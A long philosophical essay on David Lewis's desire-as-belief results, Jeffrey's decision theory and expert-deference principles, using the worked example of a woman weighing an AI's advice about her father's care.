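# Replies to Lewis's desire-as-belief results, and whether they let an agent learn values from an AI

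## Desires, beliefs about the good, and how decision theory represents them

According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) set out the thesis in order to refute it, and philosophers have argued since about how much his refutation rules out. They argue within Bayesian decision theory, which represents beliefs and desires as numbers and specifies how beliefs should change with evidence. If some version of the thesis holds, a person could acquire new desires much as she acquires new beliefs, by taking in evidence about what is good, and that evidence could include what others tell her.

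Ana has to decide whether her father stays at home or moves to a care home. The weather service forecasts a hard winter, and her father's house is old and difficult to heat. An AI system, to which she has described the situation, tells her that it would be better if he stayed. Allowing for how often such forecasts fail, she becomes more confident that the winter will be hard, so keeping him at home looks less attractive. Can she likewise treat the AI's statement as evidence that staying would be good, and then want it more because she believes more firmly that it is good?

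Some of what the AI tells Ana may be ordinary factual information. If she suspects that it has drawn on studies of how old people fare after a move, its answer bears on her father's likely health, and she can use it like any other forecast. The case is harder if she and the AI agree about every relevant fact and the AI still holds that staying is better. To be persuaded, she would have to change her basic values, meaning her ranking of possibilities that are fully specified in every factual respect.

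### The Humean view and its opponents

David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II*, his 1996 sequel, Lewis (1999) takes "passions" to cover all desires, including calm ones, and "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief. On this reading, Hume's claim is that people's actions serve, or ought to serve, their desires according to their beliefs.

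A stronger doctrine is also often called Humean. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, trace it to Hume's distrust of necessary connections between distinct things. As they state it, no belief rationally requires a particular desire, and no desire rationally requires a particular belief. An anti-Humean denies at least one of these claims. She may hold that anyone who believes to some degree that something is good is rationally required to desire it to a corresponding degree. Suppose the AI convinces Ana that her father's staying would be better, but she still has no desire for him to stay. A Humean may find her odd but cannot point to a mistake in her reasoning, whereas this anti-Humean thinks she has made one.

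Lewis offers the anti-Humean an example. A member of a philosophy department must vote to hire either Neiss, an affable old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but a slightly better philosopher. He wants Neiss as a colleague but reluctantly votes for Meane, because he believes that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved him against his desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, with enthusiasm and pleasure in the prospect, and others are cold, like the desire to hire the best candidate available. On this account, the voter was moved by a cold desire. The reply is hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because a Humean can posit a cold desire wherever a belief about the good seems to motivate someone.

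Another argument for the anti-Humean starts from how desires respond to evidence. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will decide whether she wants it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather, as one would expect if the desire were a belief. But a Humean can accept the example too, and say that the traveller already liked good food and fine sights and is working out whether this trip would supply them. The example distinguishes the two views only if evidence can also shift a desire that serves no further desire, which is Ana's hard case.

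### Jeffrey's theory

Lewis posed the question within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the objects of both belief and desire are propositions. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. If A is the proposition that Ana's father stays at home, then A is the set of all worlds where he stays, whatever else happens in them. Ana's possible acts are also propositions, the ones she can make true.

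Two functions describe Ana's state of mind. Her credence function C gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1, her degree of belief in it. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, explains these numbers using ticket prices. If Ana's credence in a mild winter is 0.6, she thinks $6 is the right price for a ticket that pays $10 if the winter is mild and nothing otherwise. Credences must obey the laws of probability. Jeffrey argues for this by showing that someone whose prices break the law of addition would accept a set of trades that loses her money however things turn out.

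Her desirability function V gives each proposition a number for how much she would welcome its truth. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) describes the standard reading of V as "news value", a reading Jeffrey owed to the statistician Leonard Savage. V(A) is high if it would be good news that her father is staying.

One rule ties the two functions together. A proposition can usually come true in several ways, and its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, each weighted by how likely it is given the proposition. If the propositions S₁, S₂ and so on divide up the possibilities without overlap, then

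V(A) = sum over i of V(A and Sᵢ) × C(Sᵢ given A).

Let S be the proposition that the winter is mild, and suppose that Ana values the four combinations as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Mild winter | Hard winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father stays at home | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Father moves to a care home | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Her credence in a mild winter is 0.6 whichever she chooses. So the desirability of his staying is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66, and that of his moving is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.56, which means she prefers that he stay.

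The weights are credences given the proposition being evaluated. The weather does not depend on where an old man lives, so the two rows have the same weights. If the table had instead distinguished worlds where he has a bad fall from worlds where he does not, the rows would have needed different weights, since a fall may be more likely in a house with steep stairs. The rule also implies that no proposition can be better than all the ways it might come true, or worse than all of them.

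A Humean can accept everything so far. On the standard picture, as Bradley and List (2009) describe it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, an agent's desire for a proposition that can come true in more than one way depends partly on her beliefs, because it is an average weighted by her credences. Her desire for a proposition true at just one world is independent of her beliefs, because there is nothing to average. The theory does not prescribe which worlds she should rank high. Ana's neighbour might agree with her about every probability and still put the top row's numbers in the bottom row.

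### How credences change

When Ana reads the forecast of a hard winter, she learns a proposition F: that the service has issued such a forecast. The usual Bayesian rule is conditioning. Her new credence in any proposition X becomes her old credence in X given F:

C_new(X) = C(X given F), provided that C(F) is above 0.

The rule applies only if F is everything she has learned. Suppose she thinks the service would issue this forecast with probability 0.2 before a mild winter and 0.7 before a hard one. Her prior credence in a mild winter with this forecast was therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and her prior credence in a hard winter with this forecast was 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Given the forecast, her credence in a mild winter is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3. With the new weights and the same table entries, the value of staying falls to 0.48, while the value of moving falls only to 0.53. She now prefers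 the care home, although she values each of the four combinations as she did before.

The forecast alone does not settle Ana's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a mountaineer with good weather statistics, who still has to judge how sound the data are and whether they apply to the day of her climb. Ana's figures of 0.2 and 0.7 reflect a judgment of this kind, and the result of conditioning depends on it. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* restricts the rule to cases where experience makes the agent newly certain of some proposition without changing her conditional beliefs. If the form of the forecast made Ana doubt the weather service, 0.3 would no longer be the right answer.

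Learning can also fall short of certainty. Ana may catch the forecast on a television with the sound off and come away with a credence of only 0.8 that it was for a hard winter. Jeffrey's generalisation, now called Jeffrey conditioning, deals with this. Where experience shifts her credences over a set of exclusive and exhaustive propositions E₁, E₂ and so on,

C_new(X) = sum over i of C(X given Eᵢ) × C_new(Eᵢ).

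Her credence in a mild winter was 0.3 given the forecast and 0.8 given its absence, so after she half-sees the forecast it becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4. Both options then have a value of 0.54, so she is indifferent between them.

People's preferences may also change in other ways. *The kinematics of belief and desire* models preference change as a matter of judgment and of making up one's mind, rather than as a mechanical product of fixed desires and new information. If the AI's answer merely prompts Ana to think again and she ends up caring about different things, her values have changed, but she has not learned them from the AI in the way she learned about the winter from the forecast.

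### The thesis

The desire-as-belief thesis would let her learn them in exactly that sense. Write A° (Lewis pronounced it "A-halo") for the proposition that A is good. The thesis is that for every A, and for every rational agent,

V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis left open what goodness consists in, and Campbell (2017) notes in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* that readers may use any analysis of it they like. Hájek and Pettit specify more precisely that for each proposition A there is a proposition A° such that the desire-as-belief equation holds for every pair of credence and desirability functions. A° is therefore the same for every agent and does not change when an agent learns something.

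The equation makes sense only if both sides use the same scale. Credences must lie between 0 and 1, but desirabilities can fall outside that range. Ana might have scored outcomes from −50 for the worst to 150 for the best. Her father's staying would then have scored 82, which no credence can equal. But the choice of scale for desirability is partly arbitrary, and adding 50 and dividing by 200 turns 82 into 0.66 while preserving her preferences. Hájek and Pettit therefore restrict the thesis to agents whose desirabilities have an upper and a lower bound and whose scale runs within 0 and 1. No such rescaling exists for someone who thinks there is no limit to how good things could get. Hájek and Pettit add that even for a bounded agent, the equation fails on other scales that represent her equally well, just as water freezes at 0 only on some thermometers. The thesis therefore has to mean that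 the equality holds on some suitable scale.

On the evening before the forecast, the desirability of staying was 0.66, so according to the thesis Ana's credence that staying would be good was also 0.66. Suppose she thinks the AI would call staying good with probability 0.8 if it were good and 0.4 if it were not. If the AI then calls staying good, the calculation she used for the weather raises her credence in A° to about 0.80. Since the thesis continues to hold, V(A) also rises to about 0.80. Conditioning alone has made her want her father to stay more than she did before.

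The averaging rule shows how this case differs from the forecast. (The comparison illustrates the thesis and is not a result from the literature.) We assume the AI's statement told Ana nothing about the weather, so the weights in the top row of the table are still 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.9 and 0.3 average to 0.66. The average can reach 0.80 only if at least one of those two entries has risen. The forecast changed how likely Ana thought the outcomes were, while the AI's statement changed how much she valued them. If dividing the outcomes further by the facts never reveals a changed probability that explains the rise, her basic values have changed.

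The AI called staying "better", but the thesis allows only good and not good. Campbell regards this simplification as harmless, while Bradley and Stefánsson think it defeats the simple thesis whether or not Lewis's own argument succeeds. Lewis's argument is meant to show that no agent with interesting opinions can keep the equation true while she learns by conditioning, and Ana's calculation requires her to do both. Even if the equation survived that argument, she could learn a value from the AI only if its statement met four requirements, on content, evidence, uptake and stability.

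### Why the thesis matters to Humeans too

Lewis offered the thesis as something an anti-Humean would want, and Hájek and Pettit accept that label. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the label, mainly because they use "Humean" for a different claim, that desire is what motivates people. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version of this claim, on which there is no action without desire. Someone can believe this and still think that a rational person's desires ought to match her beliefs about the good. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Michael Smith, a well-known defender of the Humean theory, who allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together. They also point out that the thesis should cover only rational agents, since ordinary people's confused desires would refute it as a claim about human psychology.

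People who don't believe in objective values can also accept the thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest reading A° as the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. A subjectivist, who thinks that nothing is good except in relation to someone's attitudes, could still require rational people to desire things to the degree that they expect those things to satisfy them. On this reading, the AI is predicting that Ana would, on reflection, be content with having kept her father at home. She could be unsure of this, and the AI could be right about it. Bradley and Stefánsson concede that Lewis's argument would not apply to a subjectivist who held that rational people always know what will satisfy them, because the argument needs an agent who is uncertain about A°, but people who always knew this would also have nothing to learn from the AI.

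Campbell cites Graham Oddie, who calls Lewis's result "a massive problem for realism about value", and Ruth Weintraub, who says that it entails subjectivism about ethics. If Bradley and Stefánsson are right, the result is a problem for subjectivism too. The equation has the same form whether A° concerns an objective good or Ana's considered desires, so a proof against it counts against both readings. They take the dispute to be about whether rationality can require a fixed numerical relation between desiring something and believing it to be good. If Lewis's proof is sound, a person whose desires always matched her beliefs about what is desirable, in either sense, could not be fully rational.

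## Lewis's proofs that desire cannot simply equal belief about the good

Lewis published one proof against the thesis in 1988 and a much shorter one in 1996, and most later writers have worked from the shorter one. In the 1996 proof, he assumes that every rational agent satisfies V(A) = C(A°), both now and after anything she might learn. He then derives a condition on her credences that ordinary learning can violate.

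### The 1996 proof

Let A again be the proposition that Ana's father stays at home, and write C_A and V_A for the credences and desirabilities Ana would have after learning A. Bradley and Stefánsson set out the steps as follows. By the thesis, V(A) = C(A°). If Ana learned A she would still be a rational agent, so the thesis would still apply to her, and V_A(A) = C_A(A°). Because she updates by conditioning, C_A(A°) is just C(A° given A). Lewis then adds Invariance, the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged: V_A(A) = V(A). Putting these together gives

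C(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = C_A(A°) = C(A° given A).

Equating the two ends of the chain gives Independence. If Ana learned that her father was staying, her opinion about whether staying is good could not change.

Invariance can seem obvious because once Ana has learned A, conditioning on it again doesn't change the weights in the average that gives V(A). If each fully specified possibility also keeps its value, the average stays the same. Bradley and Stefánsson still reject Invariance, because they hold that a proposition loses its desirability as one becomes certain of it.

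Many credence functions satisfy independence, but Ana can satisfy it today and violate it tomorrow without making any mistake. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 that her father will stay and a credence of 1/2 that staying would be good, and sees no connection between the two questions. She then gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4.

Now she learns "A or A°", that her father will stay or that staying would be good (or both). That sounds like a strange thing to find out, but an AI could bring it about. Suppose Ana knows that the AI approves of a plan in just two circumstances: when the plan is good, and when the user is going to carry it out anyway. It approves of keeping her father at home. This rules out only the combination in which he moves and staying would not have been good, and conditioning spreads her credence evenly over the other three. (The AI is an invented illustration;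 the update is the one in Lewis's argument.)

| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He stays, and staying is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays, and staying is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He moves, and staying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He moves, and staying would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| C(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Her credence that staying would be good has risen to 2/3. Her credence that it would be good given that he stays is still 1/2, since the AI would have approved of his staying in either of the top two cases. Applied directly, the thesis implies that the desirability of his staying is now 2/3. Applied to the state she would be in if she learned that he stays, and combined with Invariance, it implies that the desirability is 1/2.

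The example generalizes to any case in which Ana gives A and A° some credence and is not already certain that at least one of them is true. Conditioning on "A or A°" then divides C(A°) by the prior credence in "A or A°", which raises it, but leaves C(A° given A) unchanged. Other updates also make the two unequal. Bradley and List use "not both A and A°", which in the example lowers C(A°) to 1/3 and C(A° given A) to 0. Hájek and Pettit point out that Ana need not become certain of anything. If she only moves some credence from the bottom row of the table to the row above it, C(A°) rises while C(A° given A) stays the same.

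The thesis covers all rational agents. If conditioning is rational, Ana is still one after the update, so a defender of the thesis cannot say that the equation only needed to hold beforehand. Lewis gave up the thesis rather than conditioning, and Campbell, who otherwise thinks the argument unsound, finds that preference reasonable.

### Which agents escape

In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) says the result shows that desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference. He had published a simpler proof of Lewis's 1988 result with Horacio Arló-Costa and Isaac Levi in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995). An opinionated agent has settled every question, so it has nothing left to learn, and an indifferent agent has no preferences. Collins argues that for any other agent, there is some proposition A for which learning "A or A°" makes the equation of desire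 with belief about the good false.

Ana also can't escape by being certain about value while remaining unsure about the facts, as a short calculation (not taken from these papers) shows. Suppose she values one possibility at 1 and another, incompatible with it, at 0, while leaving some third possibility open. She is then unsure whether either of the first two obtains, and the averaging rule puts the desirability of "one or the other" strictly between 0 and 1. By the thesis, her credence that "one or the other" would be good must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so she is not certain about value. To stay certain, she would have to value every open possibility alike, which would again make her indifferent.

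### The 1988 proof

In the earlier proof, Lewis let credences shift by Jeffrey conditioning. Hájek and Pettit report that he came to think this proof "needlessly complicated". It still shows better than the later one why the two sides of the equation do not stay equal. In their summary, the credence in A° changes as a linear function under such a shift, while the desirability of A changes as a quotient of linear functions.

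The four equal cells are enough to see the difference. (The calculation is an illustration and not Lewis's own.) Let the case where Ana's father stays and staying is good have value 1, and the case where he stays and staying is not good have value 0. Some experience moves Ana's credence in the first of these cases from 1/4 to x and leaves the remainder spread evenly over the other three. Her credence in A° becomes x plus a third of the remainder:

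C_new(A°) = x + (1 − x)/3 = (1 + 2x)/3.

On a graph this is a straight line. The desirability of A is an average over the two cases in which he stays, so x has to be divided by her total credence that he stays:

V_new(A) = x / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (1 + 2x).

This is a curve, because the shift has changed both how likely A is and how likely it is that A is good. At x = 1/4 both formulas give 1/2, as the thesis requires. At x = 1/2 the credence is 2/3 and the desirability is 3/4. They agree again only at x = 1, when Ana is certain. A line and a curve of this kind can meet at most twice unless they coincide throughout, so the thesis holds after every shift only if each shift happens to end at a meeting point, which is extremely unlikely.

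Lewis relied on a form of Invariance here too, but only for maximally specific propositions, as Bradley and Stefánsson note. In the example, this form of Invariance is the assumption that the values 1 and 0 stay fixed while the credences change. Bradley and Stefánsson think that even this limited form is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory.

### Asking for less than equality

Hájek and Pettit reply that it doesn't help to require only that a rational person's desires be close to her beliefs about the good, or proportional to them. The gaps between the two can be large and can go in either direction. In the table, learning "A or A°" put C(A°) above C(A° given A). If Ana had learned "A or not A°" instead, C(A°) would have fallen to 1/3, while C(A° given A) would have stayed at 1/2.

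If V(A) need only lie within some margin of C(A°), that margin has to be large. The calculations showing this, here and in the next paragraph, fill in Hájek and Pettit's remark and are not in their paper. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.01 that her father stays (A) and 0.1 that his staying is good (A°), and treats the two as independent. Learning "A or A°" raises C(A°) to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, while C(A° given A) remains 0.1. Invariance allows these two credences to differ by at most twice the margin, so the margin must be at least 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. With more extreme starting credences, it approaches 0.5. A rule that loose would let someone be nearly certain that a thing is good and still place it near the middle of her scale.

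Desire also cannot be simply proportional to belief about the good. If V(A) = k × C(A°), with the same positive k before and after learning A, then Invariance gives k × C(A°) = k × C(A° given A). Dividing by k gives C(A°) = C(A° given A), which is Independence again.

### Later results

Other authors tried to avoid the theorem by changing its setting, and several ran into similar problems. Lewis's proofs concern degrees of belief, but people often simply believe something or do not. Collins considered this qualitative case in *Belief, Desire, and Revision* (1988), the same year as Lewis's first proof. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he showed that a qualitative version of the thesis is inconsistent with plausible constraints on how such beliefs should change. The 1995 proof by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi uses degrees of belief and, as Bradley and Stefánsson observe, relies on Invariance,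 as Lewis did.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, asked whether Lewis's argument holds under rival decision theories and other rational ways of changing one's mind. They proved a stronger version of his 1996 result, then described three replies open to the anti-Humean. She can adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it is evidence for. She can also say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory lacks the means to express her view. The appeal to idealisation excludes hyper-idealised agents from a thesis that already leaves out ordinary, confused people, so anyone who makes it must explain whom the thesis still describes.

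Hájek and Pettit find that all the negative results they discuss share an assumption. Each author fixes A° before considering the agent's state of mind and keeps it fixed while that state changes. Their own reply builds on this observation.

A later theorem concerns a different thesis. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that a rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness, and that this desire-as-expectation thesis is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen, in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015), showed that it can hold together with three other conditions, which he considers reasonable, only in trivial cases. The thesis is still consistent with decision theory alone, but someone who accepts it has to give up at least one of the three conditions.

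*General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne 2016) gives the most general treatment. It argues that the usual presentations of Lewis's results assume more than the arguments need, and that a stripped-down core shows why certain replies fail. It also extends the pattern to other domains, including the "might" of "it might rain". A 2015 draft of the paper opens with four plausible-sounding principles. One is that, conditional on A's being better than B, one ought to desire A more than B. Ana would want to rely on a very similar principle, since the AI told her that staying would be *better*. Replacing "good" with "better" therefore does not obviously protect her from these results.

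### The parallel with conditionals

Another principle in Russell and Hawthorne's list equates the probability one assigns to "if A then B" with the conditional probability of B given A. Lewis attacked this principle in 1976, more than a decade before he wrote about desire. As Campbell puts the conclusion, there can be no systematic way of mapping a pair of propositions onto a third whose credence always matches the conditional credence of one given the other.

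A compact version of the argument is easy to follow. Let A be that the winter is hard and B that the father's heating fails, and suppose that some proposition S always has a credence equal to C(B given A), whatever Ana learns. If she learned B, her credence in B given A would be 1, so C(S given B) = 1. If she learned that B is false, it would be 0, so C(S given not B) = 0. Her present credence in S is the average of these two, weighted by C(B) and C(not B), which comes to C(B). Hence C(B given A) = C(B), and a hard winter can have no bearing on whether the heating fails. (The argument assumes that Ana leaves open both a hard winter with working heating and one without.)

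In both cases, the credence of a fixed proposition must match a quantity calculated on the supposition that A is true. For conditionals that quantity is C(B given A), and for desire it is V(A), an average weighted by credences given A. But when credences are updated, the two can stay equal in general only if A is irrelevant to B in the case of conditionals, and to A° in the case of desire.

Campbell argues that anyone who accepts desire-as-belief must equate C(A°) with the conditional credence that a good state of affairs obtains, given A. A° would then be the kind of proposition that Lewis's work on conditionals was meant to exclude. Campbell does not regard this as fatal to the thesis, since philosophers still dispute whether the results about conditionals are correct, and an objection based on them would in any case be a different argument from Lewis's.

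Collins groups the thesis with other attempts to treat a subjective attitude as a belief about something objective. His examples include credence as belief about objective chance and terror as belief about "objective ghastliness". An argument that the statistician Leonard Savage credited to Max Woodbury refutes some of these. Suppose a person has credence x in a proposition exactly when she is certain that its objective chance is x. If she is evenly divided between a chance of 0.9 and a chance of 0.1, her credence should be 0.5. But then she should be certain that the chance is 0.5, when in fact she is divided between the other two values.

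The same reasoning defeats a version of the desire thesis on which Ana desires a thing to degree x exactly when she is certain that it is good to degree x. Lewis's version avoids this because belief comes in degrees and goodness does not. One could let both come in degrees and say that Ana desires A to the extent that she expects it to be good, but Collins thinks this gains nothing because Lewis's argument carries over. His paper doesn't spell out the adaptation, but one can see how it would go. Invariance would require the expected goodness of A to be the same whether or not Ana supposes A. If she then learns "A, or else A is good to a high degree", she rules out only cases in which A is false and its goodness is low. That raises her overall expectation of A's goodness but leaves her expectation given A unchanged.

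### What Lewis has to assume

Hájek and Pettit describe anyone who adheres to the thesis as "epistemically paralysed", unable to change her mind in the Bayesian way. That is too strong. Suppose the AI approves with the probabilities Ana gave it at first, 0.8 if staying is good and 0.4 if it is not, whether or not her father will in fact stay. Starting from four equal cells, its approval raises the two in which staying is good to 1/3 each and lowers the other two to 1/6 each. C(A°) rises to 2/3, as it did before. But C(A° given A) also rises to 2/3, so Independence survives, and V(A) can follow without any conflict. (The numbers are again an illustration.)

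So Lewis's proof shows that the equation cannot survive every possible update, though it may still survive many. This is a serious problem for an anti-Humean who wants a necessary connection between desire and belief, because a single possible counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. Ana only needs the equation to survive the evidence she actually gets, and the two imagined AIs show that whether it does can depend on why the AI approves.

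Collins doubts that the logic of belief and desire could by itself prove Hume right about motivation. He therefore treats the theorem as a reason to look for a faulty premise, and most of the replies follow the same strategy. Each gives up one or more of these five assumptions:

- A° is one fixed proposition. Hájek and Pettit let it vary with the agent's credences and desires, and Bradley and Stefánsson also end up with value propositions whose content is not fixed. What matters for the proof is that A° stays the same while a single agent learns. Campbell reads Lewis as allowing A° to differ from one agent to another, and that alone would not block the argument.
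- Invariance holds. Bradley and Stefánsson deny it.
- An agent can update on any proposition whatever, including mixtures of fact and value such as "A or A°". Bradley and List describe credences that keep the two kinds of proposition independent, and show that the equation then survives when the agent learns ordinary facts.
- Goodness has only two levels. Broome's thesis replaces the credence that a thing is good with its expected goodness, although, if Collins is right, adding levels does not by itself stop the proof.
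- Desirability is evidential, an average weighted by credences given A. Lewis favoured causal decision theory as an account of choice, but he thought the evidential measure right for how desirable a thing is: as Hájek and Pettit explain, winning a million dollars is desirable even to someone who can do nothing to bring it about. Collins measures desirability with a different way of supposing A true, and on that measure he can prove a version of the desire-as-belief thesis.

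## What deferring to an AI on a question of value requires

Ana used the weather forecast as evidence and allowed for how often such forecasts fail. She could instead have adopted the service's opinion outright. Someone who defers to an expert in that way obeys an expert principle:

C(X given that the expert's credence in X is x) = x.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. His probability for rain, conditional on hers being 60%, is also 60%. The principle constrains his credences before he hears from her. When he learns her figure, he conditions on it, and his credence in rain then matches hers.

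Elga trusts the forecaster's information and also her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If she is drunk, he shouldn't trust her judgment. If he has been secretly seeding the clouds, she lacks information that he has, and her low probability for rain is a poor guide as it stands. He should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Where C′ is her credence function and E is his extra information,

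C(X given that her credences are C′) = C′(X given E).

Ana may not need this refinement, since she can tell an AI what she knows and ask again.

Elga thinks full deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that the most popular principles of deference also become inconsistent when applied to experts who doubt their own expertise. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions rather than one's own. An AI with sensible doubts about its own reliability would be an expert of this kind, so the simple principle is an idealisation. But deference about value faces problems even when the expert has no such doubts.

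### Reflection for belief and for desire

With desirability in place of credence, the expert principle becomes

V(A given that the AI's desirability for A is x) = x.

Here V(A given E) stands for the desirability of A and E together, though some writers place the zero point differently. If Ana satisfies the principle and learns that the AI rates her father's staying at 0.8, she will rate it at 0.8 too.

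This assumes that her numbers and the AI's are on the same scale, which isn't obvious. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, mentions the view that it makes no sense to compare such numbers even between two times in one person's life. He takes no side, and requires only that some permissible choice of scales satisfy the principle he defends.

His principle concerns a person's own later desires. The corresponding principle for belief is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection, under which people should treat their later selves as experts. Reflection has exceptions, and one of Elga's examples is a man who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and sure he can drive. The exceptions matter because the same kind of betting argument supports both Reflection and conditioning, as Briggs points out in *Distorted Reflection*.

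Still, Reflection is plausible for someone who is certain that she will change her mind only by responding rationally to evidence. Under that restriction Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, derives a counterpart for desire:

V(A given that V_later(A) = x) = x.

Suppose Ana is certain that new evidence will bring her desirability for A to x. Let E be the proposition that she receives one of the possible pieces of evidence that would have this effect. She is certain that she will later be certain of E, so by Reflection she is already certain of E. "A and E" can come true in several ways, one for each of these pieces of evidence, and each way has desirability x. V(A and E) is a weighted average of these desirabilities, so it is also x. Because Ana is certain of E, V(A) = x.

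The later judge could be an AI instead of Ana, although Schwarz doesn't make this extension. Suppose the AI started with Ana's credences and her values for worlds, and has since conditioned on evidence that includes all of hers. The same collecting and averaging then yields the expert principle for desirability.

Arntzenius's version of reflection for desire instead requires V(A) to equal the *expected* value of V_later(A), the average of the possible later values weighted by their present probabilities. He requires this only when the change of mind comes from conditioning. To support it, he imagines a friend with your initial credences and utilities who has learned more than you but may only advise you how to act. You should surely follow the friend's advice, and your better-informed later self is in the same position as the friend.

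Ana's forecast fits his version. Before it appeared, her credence that it would predict a hard winter was 0.4. That prediction would bring the value she gave to staying to 0.48, and otherwise the value would be 0.78. The weighted average, 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.78, is 0.66, which was the value she gave to staying at the time.

Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, can violate his principle. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only A, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Under evidential decision theory, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary will later see what the boxes contain, while unsure which choice she made. Whatever she sees,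 she will then value taking both at $1 more than taking A alone. So she now prefers taking A alone, even though she knows that seeing the contents will reverse her preference.

Schwarz replies that the principle is at fault and that the predictor is a distraction. Mary could face the same problem in an ordinary lottery, where a $1 ticket gives her an even chance of winning $1,000 and an administrative error gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She sensibly prefers to buy one. Later she learns whether she won but cannot remember whether she bought a ticket. Whether or not she won, she will hope that she saved the dollar. If she was confident beforehand that she would buy, the expected value she would later assign to not buying was about $500, but at the time she valued it at about 10 cents. Schwarz finds no mistake in her reasoning.

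The example doesn't refute his own version. Not buying will have a value of $1,000 for Mary exactly when she has won, and winning without having bought is worth $1,000 to her now. The two versions differ in that Arntzenius weights each piece of evidence by its probability, while Jeffrey's theory weights it by its probability given *A*. The weights are the same for Ana because the forecast doesn't depend on where her father lives, but they differ for Mary because buying a ticket affects her chance of winning.

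The lottery seems to me decisive against Arntzenius's principle if desirability means news value. It is less clear whether a similar principle holds for *choices*. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz still finds it plausible that you should choose A over B if you would find A the better choice on every possible answer to some question. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, offers a counterexample. Someone about to go into battle can buy armour or spend the money on drink, and a time-traveller will say whether he survives. Ahmed thinks the armour is a waste of money on either answer. Schwarz disagrees, because a man who expects to die without armour should suspect that armour would have saved him. They disagree about advice that one can foresee but has not yet received. Ana's AI has already given its advice, so she can rely on the version that Schwarz derived.

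### An AI that shares Ana's values

Suppose Ana has missed the forecast and the AI has seen whether the service predicted a hard winter. In every other respect it has her credences, and it values the four combinations of weather and housing exactly as she does. It will rate staying at 0.48 if the service predicted a hard winter and at 0.78 if not. When it reports 0.48, Ana can work back to the forecast and arrive at 0.48 herself. (This example and the ones that follow are illustrations, worked out here for the purpose.)

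Hearing only which option the AI rates higher would help her just as much. The AI would rate moving at 0.53 after a hard-winter forecast and at 0.58 otherwise, so it would call moving better only if the forecast was for a hard winter.

Ana's desire changed because her credences about the weather changed. No step involves a proposition about value, and she never had to keep V(A) equal to her credence in A°. Lewis's results concern that equation, so they don't apply here, and a Humean can accept every step.

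Comparative advice can be useless even when the adviser and the person advised share all their values. An AI that knew whether Mary had won the lottery, but not whether she had bought a ticket, would rate not buying a ticket $1 higher than buying one, whether or not she had won. If it told her this, she would learn nothing, and her desires should stay the same.

Most real advice depends partly on values. *What do experts know* considers an epidemiologist who recommends a lockdown. She may know little about some of its effects, such as depression among people who live alone. Her recommendation also depends on how she weighs the costs against the benefits, which is partly a question of value. Similarly, Ana might have excellent reasons to trust an AI about falls and winters, but no reason to trust it about how much an old man's independence is worth.

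### An AI with different values

Now suppose Ana and the AI agree about all the facts and compare two worlds, each specified in every factual detail. In w₁, Ana's father stays at home and dies after three contented years. In w₂, he moves and lives for five duller years. Ana ranks w₂ higher, and the AI ranks w₁ higher.

If worlds contain only ordinary facts, conditioning cannot bring her round. For any two worlds w and w′ that her evidence leaves open,

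V_new(w) − V_new(w′) = V(w) − V(w′).

The proof uses the rule for updating desires from *The kinematics of belief and desire*. On learning E, V_new(X) = V(X and E) − V(E) + V(T), where T is a tautology. If X is a single world in which E is true, then "X and E" is X, and the other two terms shift the value of every such world by the same amount. So conditioning moves credence between worlds but doesn't change their ranking. Holding the values of worlds constant instead removes the shift and gives the same ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise treat the shift as a feature of the numerical scale, not a change in which worlds are better.

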